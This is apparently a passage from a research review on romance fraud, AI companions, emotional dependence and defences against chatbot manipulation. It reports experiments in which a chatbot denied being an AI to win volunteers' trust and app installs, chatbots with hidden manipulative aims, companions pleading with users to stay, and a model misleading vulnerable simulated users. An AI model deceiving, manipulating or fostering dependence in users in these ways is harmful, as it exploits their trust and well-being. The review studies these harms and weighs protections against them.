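Pahuja and colleagues give the wrong formula for how many people stay with the chatbot when they have some insight into their own state. With a 50% threshold and users who judge their state correctly 80% of the time, the formula gives 10%. This is too low, because the chatbot keeps all of the 20% who need support. The correct figure is 25%.

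### How romance fraud works

Romance fraudsters progress from sympathy to exploitation. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied a form of this fraud called romance-baiting, in which criminals build affection and then steer the victim into a fake investment. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed five victims and 145 insiders. Traffickers had forced most of the insiders to work in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia.

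The insiders described three stages. Workers first contact many people and ask about their jobs, families, daily routines and investing experience. They drop anyone who has little money, replies rarely or stays doubtful, and keep those who seem well off and lonely. Over the following weeks or months, they send frequent personal messages, show interest in whatever the victim likes, and tell an invented life story. The invented person is usually wealthy, so victims have less reason to suspect a financial motive.

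Once a victim trusts this person, senior specialists take over. They introduce a fake trading platform that shows early profits and may let the victim withdraw some money. They then press for larger sums and invent fees or technical errors when the victim tries to take money out.

Criminals therefore use what victims reveal about themselves to decide who is worth pursuing and then to seem compatible with them. In one criminal company of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of staff worked on the first two stages, finding suitable people and winning their trust.

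### Reported losses

In 2025, the FBI recorded 23,159 complaints of confidence and romance fraud, with losses of $929.3 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. People aged 60 or over made 44% of the complaints and reported 63% of the losses. The category also includes calls from criminals who pretend to be a relative in distress, so not all of this money was lost to romance scams.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) reports a higher total. It announced that losses to romance scams had risen by 22% to "$1.48 million", which must be a slip for $1.48 billion. Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* cites commission figures of 55,604 reports and more than $1.16 billion in losses for the first nine months of 2025.

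The announcement also puts the loss at $2,020 per person. This is probably a median, because the nine-month figures average about $21,000 per report. If so, half of the people who reported a loss lost about $2,000 or less, and a much smaller number lost enough to raise the average to about ten times the median.

Adding the two agencies' totals could count some cases twice, because the commission's database includes reports from other government agencies. Both totals are also too low, since many victims never report a fraud. An FTC official quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* said reported losses are only a fraction of the real ones.

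### What AI already does in these frauds

Only 626 of the confidence and romance fraud complaints in the FBI's figures mentioned AI, with losses of $19.0 million, about 2% of the total. But these figures depend on what victims noticed. From 2024 onwards, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them reported that ChatGPT was part of their daily work. These insiders can't represent the whole industry, since the researchers found them largely through charities and survivor networks, but the contrast suggests that victims seldom know when scammers have used AI to write to them.

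| Part of the fraud | Documented use of AI | Not documented outside experiments |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Fake profiles; some gangs are trying out AI-written opening messages | |
| Building trust | Translating, polishing and drafting replies for workers to send; changing faces in short video calls | An AI system that conducts the whole relationship by itself |
| Taking the money | None reported by the insiders, who said that senior staff handle this stage | An AI system that persuades someone to hand over savings |

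Insiders said cost was the main obstacle to further automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than commercial models. Gressel and colleagues expect this to change as prices fall and police raid more compounds. That forecast is reasonable, but their claim that 87% of the labour could easily be automated is based on the staffing of one company and on the assumption that a language model could do the work as well as people.

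### A week with two strangers

To test that assumption, Gressel and colleagues asked volunteers, mostly from a university community, to spend at least 15 minutes a day for a week texting two new acquaintances. The volunteers believed both were people, but one was a program built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o in support. The program made typing errors, waited before replying and denied being an AI. All the conversations were platonic. Of the 32 volunteers who started, 22 finished.

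Those 22 participants trusted the program more than the human partner (*p* = 0.007 for the combined score). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and a sense of connection, while the program's lead on reliability could have been due to chance. Participants sent the program 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive".

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten participants (46%) agreed when the program asked, and four (18%) agreed when the human partner asked. Whether chance could explain this gap depends on how many people agreed to both requests. If all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the program's, a standard test for paired answers gives *p* = 0.03, but if none of them did, it gives 0.18. The requests also differed, since the program recommended a productivity app and the human partners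 recommended a puzzle game.

The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and did this as part of their ordinary jobs. They lacked the practice of real fraudsters and, as Gressel and colleagues point out, the desperation of people who face violence if they miss a quota. The experiment is good evidence that a program can win a stranger's trust over a week of texting, but weak evidence that it would do so better than a professional criminal. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than handing over one's savings.

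The experiment shows that AI can exploit the trust people place in one another. It doesn't show that people trust machines in the same way, because the participants thought they were texting a person. Once they learned that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Zhan and colleagues' trial is better evidence about whether this trust carries over to machines, because its participants knew what they were talking to, but it concerned personal details, not money.

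Filters that look for harmful messages are unlikely to catch such a program. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 imitation romance-baiting conversations that stopped before any request for money, and ran three companies' moderation tools on them. None detected the fraud, and the few flags they raised were false alarms, such as when one tool classed a friendly remark as harassment. The messages were harmful only because of the purpose behind them, as with the chatbots that had hidden objectives.

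### Greed, authority and plain deception

A sceptic might say that affection has little to do with fraud, and that people lose money because they are greedy, obey authority or simply believe a lie. The overall totals partly support this. Confidence and romance fraud made up less than 5% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion, and email fraud against businesses, often by criminals posing as a company's executives, for $3 billion. Criminals pretending to be government officials took $798 million, nearly as much as romance fraudsters. An FTC official quoted in PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* attributed about half of the losses reported to the commission to investment scams.

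Some of these frauds exploit emotions without relying on emotional trust. A driver may pay a fake road toll because she fears losing her registration. She doesn't care what the toll agency thinks of her, so staying detached from other people wouldn't protect her.

However, the official categories sort frauds by the story the criminal told, not by why the victim believed it. The FBI counts $7.2 billion of the investment losses as cryptocurrency fraud, which it describes as long-term psychological manipulation that can begin on a dating app. The investment figures therefore probably include some romance-baiting, but they don't show how much.

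Greed and affection can also influence the same victim. Fake profits might well tempt an investor who felt nothing for the person recommending the investment, particularly if she had already withdrawn some money. A victim in love has a further reason to listen and, like Maya with Leo, a reason not to ask for proof.

The best evidence that affection matters is indirect. Criminal gangs that want only money spend weeks or months on friendly conversation before they mention an investment, which would be a waste of time if a cold offer worked as well. They may spend some of that time weeding out people who would never pay, so affection may contribute less than the effort suggests. A direct test would compare how people respond to the same offer from someone they have just met and from someone they have grown fond of. Gressel and colleagues found that people trusted the program more and complied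 with it more often, but no group in their study received the request from a stranger, so the finding doesn't establish that trust was the reason people complied.

All these frauds depend on deception, and most of the money probably goes to criminals the victims never cared about. In romance fraud, affection seems to make the lie believable, as a uniform or an official letterhead does in other frauds. Unlike a letterhead, affection also makes it feel disloyal to check.

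## Attachment, dependence and loss

Affection can end in hurt even when nobody is deliberately exploiting it, as a romance fraudster would. Suppose Leo tells a companion app about his day every night in the months after his marriage ends. One evening he writes that the flat is too quiet, and the app replies with three tips for better sleep instead of its usual teasing, because the company has switched to a new model. Nobody has lied to Leo or asked him for money, yet he feels as though a friend has stopped liking him.

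### How comfort becomes a bond

Bonds like Leo's can grow through repetition. A message that soothes him on one bad night gives him a reason to write again on the next. The more he writes, the more the app can store about him, and the better its replies fit. Meanwhile his friends hear less of his news, so they are less able to comfort him when he does ring, and the app becomes the easier choice. Eventually he may feel distressed just because the app is unavailable.

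By then Leo is emotionally dependent, meaning he relies on one source of comfort that crowds out others and is distressing to lose. Frequent use alone wouldn't make him dependent. If he talked to the app every night but still saw Maya every weekend, losing the app might sadden him without leaving him isolated.

Psychologists use "attachment" to mean something more specific than fondness. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, lists four signs of it: wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them for safety when distressed, relying on them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and feeling distress at separation.

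*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts a study by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 Reddit posts about Replika from 2017 to 2021. Some users treated the app as both a refuge and a secure base, and some had told it secrets they had told no one else. Those who became dependent felt that Replika had its own needs and emotions, which they had to look after. Maya feels something similar when Leo asks her to stay, but she has good evidence that Leo can be lonely.

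People can also form such bonds with chatbots that are not marketed as companions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, 33% of whom had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly to general-purpose chatbots, though only 4% did so daily. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that many users drift from practical tasks to emotional support within a few days, often without meaning to.

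### When a company changes the companion

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. Replika's parent company, Luka, responded by removing erotic role play for users everywhere. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes the effect on users. About half of them had a romantic relationship with their companion, and many had paid for a subscription that allowed sexual conversation. Companions that had flirted back now said "let's change the subject". Users didn't know why the change had happened or how long it would last. Some wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February return to their original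 companions.

The hurt seems to have had two sources. People may feel rejected when a partner suddenly refuses to flirt, and bereaved when the partner no longer behaves like himself. De Freitas and colleagues propose that the feeling of bereavement depends on whether users think the companion is still the same individual. Earlier research suggests that people are more likely to see someone as a different person after a change in morals or personality than after a change in memories. If that applies to chatbots, Leo's companion could seem like a stranger to him even if it still had every detail of his divorce in memory.

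The researchers also surveyed 101 Replika users about eight relationships, from strangers to close friends and favourite brands. On average, these users felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. But the researchers recruited them through Reddit forums for Replika enthusiasts, so the result describes a devoted minority, as the paper acknowledges.

OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 affected many more people. The company had announced GPT-5 in advance. Users found it colder and less flattering than GPT-4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

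De Freitas and his colleagues (2026) compared the two updates using 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each one. Boles (2026) gives the main results in *Chatbot attachment issues*.

| Measure | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts afterwards | 38% | 33% |
| Effect size (*h*) | 0.59 | 0.30 |
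| Posts about loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss became more common after both updates. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The effect sizes are calculated from the rounded percentages.

The timing suggests that the updates probably caused the change in the forums. Their effect on individual users' feelings is less certain, because upset people may have posted more and contented people less. Some negative posts were presumably complaints from customers who had lost a feature they paid for. The change was larger among Replika users, which fits the idea that closer bonds bring greater hurt. But their update also came without warning and removed a sexual feature, so closeness may not be the only reason.

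The mental health figures need particular care because they are based on the words people used, such as "depressed" or "can't cope", and cover only posts that already expressed loss. According to *Alignment Is Not Enough*, the earlier working paper found that posts about mental health rose fivefold in the Replika forum, from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts, which is still only about one post in 150.

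Grief also does not show that the relationship was bad for the person grieving. On Nussbaum's account of emotion, to grieve is to recognize that something valuable is gone, and people mourn good marriages more than bad ones. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. In his view, the problem is that it exposes them to whatever the company does next.

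A company can change how millions of companions behave overnight, for reasons that may be good but have nothing to do with any one user. Luka was responding to a regulator's concern for children, and a less flattering ChatGPT could be expected to give better advice than the sycophantic version of April 2025. Once people are attached to a harmful feature, removing it can hurt them too. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, expect such losses to become more frequent as governments require more protection for vulnerable users.

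### Relief from loneliness

Companions do, however, give comfort while they last. In experiments reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues found that a short conversation with a companion relieved loneliness about as much as one with another person, and that the relief recurred during a week of daily use.

Feeling better after each conversation does not necessarily make a person less lonely. In the University of British Columbia's experiment, only the students who texted a stranger instead of a chatbot became less lonely over time. The chatbot did seem to ease negative moods, and UBC quotes the researchers as warning that the study does not show that chatbots are harmful. One of them, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that the chatbot gave students no chance to feel that they mattered by supporting someone in return. Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist interviewed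 by Fortune (2026), thinks that chatbot conversations lack the sense of being known by another person. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

The students in that study had thousands of potential friends nearby. Elizabeth Dunn, its senior author, says that AI companions might do more for isolated people. Not everyone has a stranger to text with every day, and someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone may gain from a chatbot even if a person would help more.

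*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships, though those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more. The trial was small, so it could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

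### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. For 28 days, 981 people talked to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. This made nine groups, with no control group that went without a chatbot.

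People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end (β = 0.03), socialised less (β = −0.05) and were more dependent on it (β = 0.10), even after adjusting for their starting scores. This is the trial's best-known result, but it can't establish that heavy use made people lonely, because time spent beyond the minimum wasn't randomly assigned. Participants chose how much longer to talk, and those having a bad month may have talked for longer.

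The randomized results are unclear. The March 2025 version reports that people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. Another abstract of the same trial, titled *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. It would be unwise to conclude from this that voices protect people or that personal conversations make them lonely.

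Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did average time with other people. Fang and colleagues point out that either change could be due to the season or the holidays, because the study had no comparison group without a chatbot. Most participants also used the chatbot very little, averaging about five minutes a day, and started with low emotional dependence (1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5). Leo's nightly conversations are much more intense.

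### A month with a friendlier model

Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, randomly varied how relationship-seeking the model's replies were. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B that distinguished friendly, emotionally expressive replies from cold, formal ones, and added it to the model's activity, multiplied by a number, λ. At λ = 1 the replies expressed emotion, claimed experiences of the model's own and showed interest in the user. At λ = −1 they were cold and impersonal, and at λ = 0 the model behaved as usual.

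Each of the 2,028 adults in the survey talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and the rest politics. The table compares people who talked to the relationship-seeking versions with those who talked to the relationship-avoiding ones. Most ratings ran from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Found the model engaging | +7.4 points |
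| Found it helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Felt understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Felt sad when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Saw it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intended to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Mood just after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

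The relationship-seeking models made people more attached but no better off. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in emotional health between these models and cold ones is unusually narrow, from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a trivial difference. Both kinds of model may still have been better or worse for emotional health than no chatbot.

Research on addiction distinguishes liking something from wanting it, because people can go on craving what they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues see signs of this with AI models. People found the friendlier models more engaging, but the gap fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, while sadness at the end of conversations grew. However, the sadness doesn't necessarily indicate addiction, since it rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and it rose with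 the cold models too.

The researchers also sorted participants by how their ratings changed, and found that 23% wanted the model more while liking it less, which they call a sign of "dependency formation". For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model, about one more showed this pattern, rising to about one in 11 when the conversations were also emotional. These figures seem to count anyone whose sadness rose while their enjoyment fell, however small the changes, so they don't estimate how many people became dependent in the ordinary sense. The one-in-23 figure also relies on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.025), and a conventional two-sided test would have put it on the border of significance.

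What people did is more convincing than these categories. At the end of the study, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Kirk and colleagues write that people were twice as likely to do this after a month as after a single conversation, but their figure of 2.02 is an odds ratio. If 44% said goodbye after a month, that ratio implies that about 28% did after one conversation, so people were about 1.6 times as likely to do it after a month. A formal reply to an affectionate farewell can apparently hurt, even from a machine. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

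Attachment was strongest at a warmth level of λ = 0.5 and fell when the model became effusive. The researchers had GPT-4.1 score 100 models on the same qualities, and the median model from 2025 scored about 0.28. If the scores are right, commercial chatbots are already fairly close to the level of warmth that produces the most attachment.

Participants who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health after a month than those who discussed politics (−0.06 standard deviations). They did no worse than a separate group who had talked to the model only once, so the emotional conversations may have replaced something slightly better for them rather than harmed them. This explanation is tentative because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to these two groups. The researchers also report that political conversations improved emotional health by 0.09 standard deviations,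 with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25. One of these numbers is probably a misprint, because the estimate is much closer to the bottom of the interval than to the top.

### Confiding in a chatbot and feeling worse

Some of the most worrying findings on well-being come from surveys of people who chose their own AI companions. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. People who said they used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than people who gave other reasons (β = −0.48). Among these users, those who confided more in the chatbot reported even lower well-being.

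This study can't show that confiding caused the unhappiness, as the paper acknowledges, because everyone answered at a single point in time. A person who is grieving or depressed has more painful things to confide, and the chats that participants donated fit this explanation. Emotional distress came up in 61% of the highly revealing conversations and suicidal thoughts in 18%. Leo's divorce would explain both his unhappiness and how much he had to tell the app.

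The finding is also tentative. Only 11.8% of participants, about 133 people, gave companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot. When the researchers instead identified companionship from how people described their chatbots, half the sample qualified, and the connection with self-disclosure was no longer significant. Among users in general, confiding more was, if anything, associated with slightly higher well-being.

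*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) was better able to show the order of events because it surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. How intensively people used the chatbot at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later. But people who were still heavily involved with it tended to have lower well-being, and they spent less time with others in person.

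The researchers interpret this as displacement, in which time with the chatbot replaces time with people. Each standard deviation of more intense use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time in person, and each standard deviation of time in person went with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplied together, these link more intense use to well-being only about 0.02 standard deviations lower, a tenth of what researchers conventionally call a small effect. More importantly, the researchers measured time in person only in the second survey, so the data would look much the same if people had lost touch with their friends first and then turned to the chatbot. Another problem is that 63% of participants dropped out, although the researchers adjusted for some of the differences between them and those who stayed.

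Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. People who felt less connected on a broader measure of social connection later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict lower connection later.

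Vulnerability therefore seems to lead to heavier use, which may in turn add to loneliness. The first link is better supported. Zhang and colleagues' first survey found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, and Dunn says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that people seem more inclined to turn to AI as they become lonelier. Findings on the second link depend on how researchers ask about loneliness. PsyPost notes that Folk and Dunn's study was observational and relied on self-reports, so a change in circumstances, such as a move to a new city, could have caused both trends.

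### The dispute over attachment and addiction

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), presented at CHI, a conference on how people use computers, examines 334 Reddit posts by people who call themselves addicted to chatbots and finds three patterns. Some escape into role play, some treat the chatbot as a companion, and some follow one question after another down "epistemic rabbit holes". Only the second pattern clearly involves a relationship. A person who stays up until four in the morning asking about Byzantine history may have a serious problem, but the cause is probably not attachment to the chatbot.

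Readers can learn from the posts what compulsive use feels like, but not how common it is, since people who use chatbots without trouble have little reason to post. None of the posts amounts to a diagnosis.

A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, is more sceptical. According to Dolan, they examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that none adequately demonstrates either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Enjoying a chatbot's company or turning to it for reassurance is neither. They judge attachment by the four signs from attachment theory, and problematic use by whether people lose control of the habit, put it ahead of other priorities, or continue despite real harm.

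The review is right that researchers use these words too loosely. Kirk and colleagues measured sadness at separation, which is one of the four signs, while Laestadius and colleagues found descriptions of a refuge and a secure base in posts by different people. To establish attachment in the strict sense, researchers would need to find the signs in the same people. An addiction study would have to document lost control and harm, not just sadness when a trial ends.

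But attachment may still exist even though the 12 studies don't prove it. The original search records no longer exist, so the reviewers had to check and partly rebuild their selection, and they don't claim to have found every study. Their search also stopped at the end of 2025, before Zhang and colleagues published their year-long follow-up.

The dispute matters most for treatment, where a wrong label could lead a clinician to treat a harmless habit or overlook a dangerous one. It matters less for understanding hurt, because people can feel rejected without strict attachment, as Cyberball shows. The Replika users who wrote of heartbreak were in pain whether or not their bond met all four criteria.

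### Who is most at risk

Some people can thrive with an AI companion while others get worse with the same one. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, suggests that companions intensify whatever emotional state a user is already in. This would explain the difference, but an explanation that fits every outcome is hard to test with interviews.

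Lonely people have the most to gain from AI companions and probably the most to lose. Dolan describes a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90% were lonely and 90% felt moderate or high social support from the app. Such support could be especially valuable to people with few friends, but Zhang and colleagues' first survey found no sign that using AI for companionship made up for a small social network. Companionship use was associated with lower well-being to about the same degree whether people had many close relationships or few. The survey can't establish cause, so it weakens Dunn's suggestion about isolated people but doesn't refute it.

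In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who had used companion apps before ended up more dependent on the chatbot, as did people who trusted it more. People who were more inclined to become attached to others were lonelier at the end. These results come from many exploratory analyses, so some may be due to chance.

A 2025 survey cited in *Living with AI Companions* found that about three quarters of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month. There is good reason for concern, because teenagers have less experience of relationships to compare a companion with. But the trials and long-term surveys described here studied adults, so they don't show how a month or a year with a companion affects a 14-year-old.

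For people in mental distress, a bad reply can do more damage than the loss of a companion. Scientific American reports that many users praised Replika for helping with mental health problems and making them feel less alone, but that when one user asked about killing themselves, it replied that this would be a good thing. The company later said it had trained its models to respond more safely, and current systems are very different. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) describes reports of emotional dependence, worsening symptoms and self-harm among people with and without a psychiatric diagnosis, as well as short-term relief from loneliness. These reports show that serious harm can occur in connection with chatbots, but not how often chatbots cause or prevent it.

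### Deaths and lawsuits

Several families have sued chatbot companies over deaths. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in Florida in October 2024, a mother alleged that her 14-year-old son's relationship with a Character.AI chatbot contributed to his suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, parents alleged that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son's suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility.

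In May 2025, the judge in the Garcia case allowed most of the claims to proceed. At that stage a court asks whether the allegations would be unlawful if true, so the judge did not decide whether they were true. In January 2026, the parties agreed to settle, as did those in several similar cases. A settlement ends a case without a ruling on what caused a death, and companies may settle because they expect to lose or because a trial would be costly and painful for everyone.

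Court documents can still be informative, because they contain conversations that would otherwise remain private. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are studying such documents to learn how relationships with chatbots develop and when someone might have intervened, according to Lindahl. But the parties choose what to file with their own case in mind, and these cases are among the worst that have occurred. The documents may help identify warning signs, but researchers would also need to check how often the same signs appear in conversations that end harmlessly.

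## What protects people

Lawsuits over chatbots usually begin after someone has been harmed. Other protections can work earlier. A user may recognise manipulation as it happens, a label may remind her that she is talking to a program, or a designer may prevent the program from sending manipulative messages. Laws can require both the labels and the design safeguards.

### Recognising a tactic

Maya would probably discount a compliment from a shop assistant, because she knows the assistant wants to sell her a coat. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that theories of persuasion had ignored this kind of knowledge. They proposed that people learn what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to cope with those tactics. Once Maya recognises the compliment as a tactic, she can discount it, argue, leave, or decide that it is harmless and buy the coat anyway.

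But she has to suspect something first. *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of notes on consumer research, summarises a 2000 paper by Campbell and Kirmani, which found that whether people infer a persuasive motive depends on how easily such motives come to mind and how much attention they can spare. Leo can't spare much when he writes to a chatbot at three in the morning. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compared people who focus on avoiding losses with those who focus on making gains. The two groups judged a brand differently only when the advertiser's intent was neither obvious nor well hidden. Even then, the people focused on gains became as wary as the others once something else had made them suspicious.

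People may miss pleasant tactics because they feel no discomfort. A guilt trip is uncomfortable, which gives a person some reason to ask what the other party wants. Reassurance gives her no such reason, and she may not want to look for one. In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, few users voiced suspicion of a chatbot that steered them pleasantly in emotional problems. Experience with advertising may not help much. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes persuasion knowledge as literacy in common marketing tactics, and advice about a friend doesn't look like marketing.

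### Warnings during a conversation

An interface called DISARM is meant to make people more suspicious of chatbots that may be manipulating them. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested it on 488 adults in the United States who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a hidden harmful aim, such as steering people towards risky investments, and could choose from 17 manipulative tactics. After its third reply, 238 participants saw a notice that it might be manipulating them. From then on, a tag marked each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could click on the reply to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 participants talked to the same chatbot without warnings.

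Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Those without warnings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, and those with warnings moved 3.3 points, or 78% less (*d* = 0.50). The warnings also lowered trust in the chatbot's intentions from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.84). They had less effect on whether people planned to follow its advice (*d* = 0.52).

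These results are impressive, but the interface relied on information it wouldn't have in real life. The chatbot had instructions to choose its tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM took its labels from that plan. A company that wanted to manipulate its users would be unlikely to provide one. When two of Smith and colleagues labelled the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement), and a language model's labels barely matched theirs (0.01 to 0.11).

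The experiment also had no honest chatbot for comparison, so it is unclear whether the warnings made people more discerning or just more suspicious. A false warning might have made people distrust good advice just as much, which would be a serious drawback in an interface that sometimes gives warnings by mistake. Because the warnings revealed both the chatbot's tactics and its hidden aim, the experiment can't show whether knowing the aim alone would have been enough.

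Even when warned, people rarely confronted the chatbot. About 40% of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives. They disputed its claims about six times as often as they challenged its motives, for instance by pointing out that its advice didn't fit their circumstances. People who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim, though they may have been easier to persuade from the start.

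Before the experiment, Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version of the interface. When the manipulation was obvious, people saw little reason to open the warnings. One person said the tags clarified "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". The interface therefore seems most useful when someone feels uneasy but can't tell why.

Disclosing a conflict of interest might be less useful to someone who is attached to a chatbot. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest sometimes felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. Similarly, someone who learned that a companion stood to gain from their staying might still stay, because leaving would show distrust. We don't know whether people feel such pressure with a companion they have known for months, because the participants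 had only one conversation.

### Labels and reminders

An AI label should help most when users would otherwise think they were talking to a person. It would have made an obvious difference to the volunteers whom Gressel and colleagues' program befriended by text. But companion app users already know that their companion is a program, and Martin, the Danish man whose AI character begged him to keep her, knew it throughout. A label makes a sympathetic reply feel slightly less caring, but in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues it didn't significantly reduce the influence of sycophantic advice.

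Regular reminders that a chatbot is a program could help people who forget this, but would do less for those who respond to an AI companion as they would to fiction. A reminder about time gives users a convenient point to stop, whatever they believe about the chatbot.

No trial seems to have compared attached users who received such reminders with those who did not, though one would be fairly easy to run. An app could send reminders to half of its willing users for a month, then compare how long each group talked, how lonely they felt and how much time they spent with other people. It should also check for harm. If Leo has turned to a companion because nobody else is awake, a reminder that nobody is there could hurt him. Reminders every two hours would miss most people, since participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial used their chatbot for about five minutes a day on average.

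### Safer designs

Designers can remove manipulative messages so that users don't have to resist them. The simplest change is to have the app say a plain goodbye when a user leaves. Flourish, the only app in De Freitas and colleagues' audit without manipulative farewells, shows that this is practical. Designers would have to remove hints about "one more thing" as well as pleas to stay, since the hints kept people longest.

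They could also stop a companion from claiming to be lonely or to suffer when the user leaves. Such claims imply that the user should look after something whose needs they can't check. The evidence for this limit is only suggestive, and comes from the pleading robot and the survey of companion app users. The limit would still allow warmth, since a companion can sympathise with Leo about his divorce without claiming that it will be miserable when he goes to bed. If AI systems have feelings, the limit might suppress a true report. But developers already shape what their systems claim to feel, so such reports are weak evidence even without the limit.

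A third measure is to separate advice from sales. A company could place advertisements outside the conversation and give the model no information about who had paid for them. Users wouldn't have to watch for sales tactics, because the model would have nothing to sell. Some conflicts of interest would remain, because a company that sells subscriptions still profits when people find it hard to leave.

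Smith and colleagues suggest that the chatbot should respond when users resist. If someone asks for the other side of an argument or tells it to stop pushing, it could present competing views, drop its aim or pass the conversation to a different system. This is a sensible safeguard against aims that emerge by accident in training, but a company that chose the aim deliberately would have little reason to add it.

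To find out whether these protections work, companies need to measure what happens to users, because the number of manipulative phrases a chatbot uses is a poor guide to how much users' beliefs change. Companies could randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot, then ask later about their beliefs, their well-being and whether they wished they had left sooner. A company would need about 6,300 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in well-being, which is a modest number for a popular app.

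Averages can still hide serious harm. Suppose a new version makes 2% of users worse off by a full standard deviation and leaves everyone else unaffected. The average falls by only 0.02 standard deviations, and the company would need about 39,000 people per version to detect the drop reliably. If it could identify the vulnerable users beforehand and study them separately, fewer than 20 per version would be enough. There is good reason to look for such people, because in experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to mislead a vulnerable 2% of simulated users.

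### The law in late 2026

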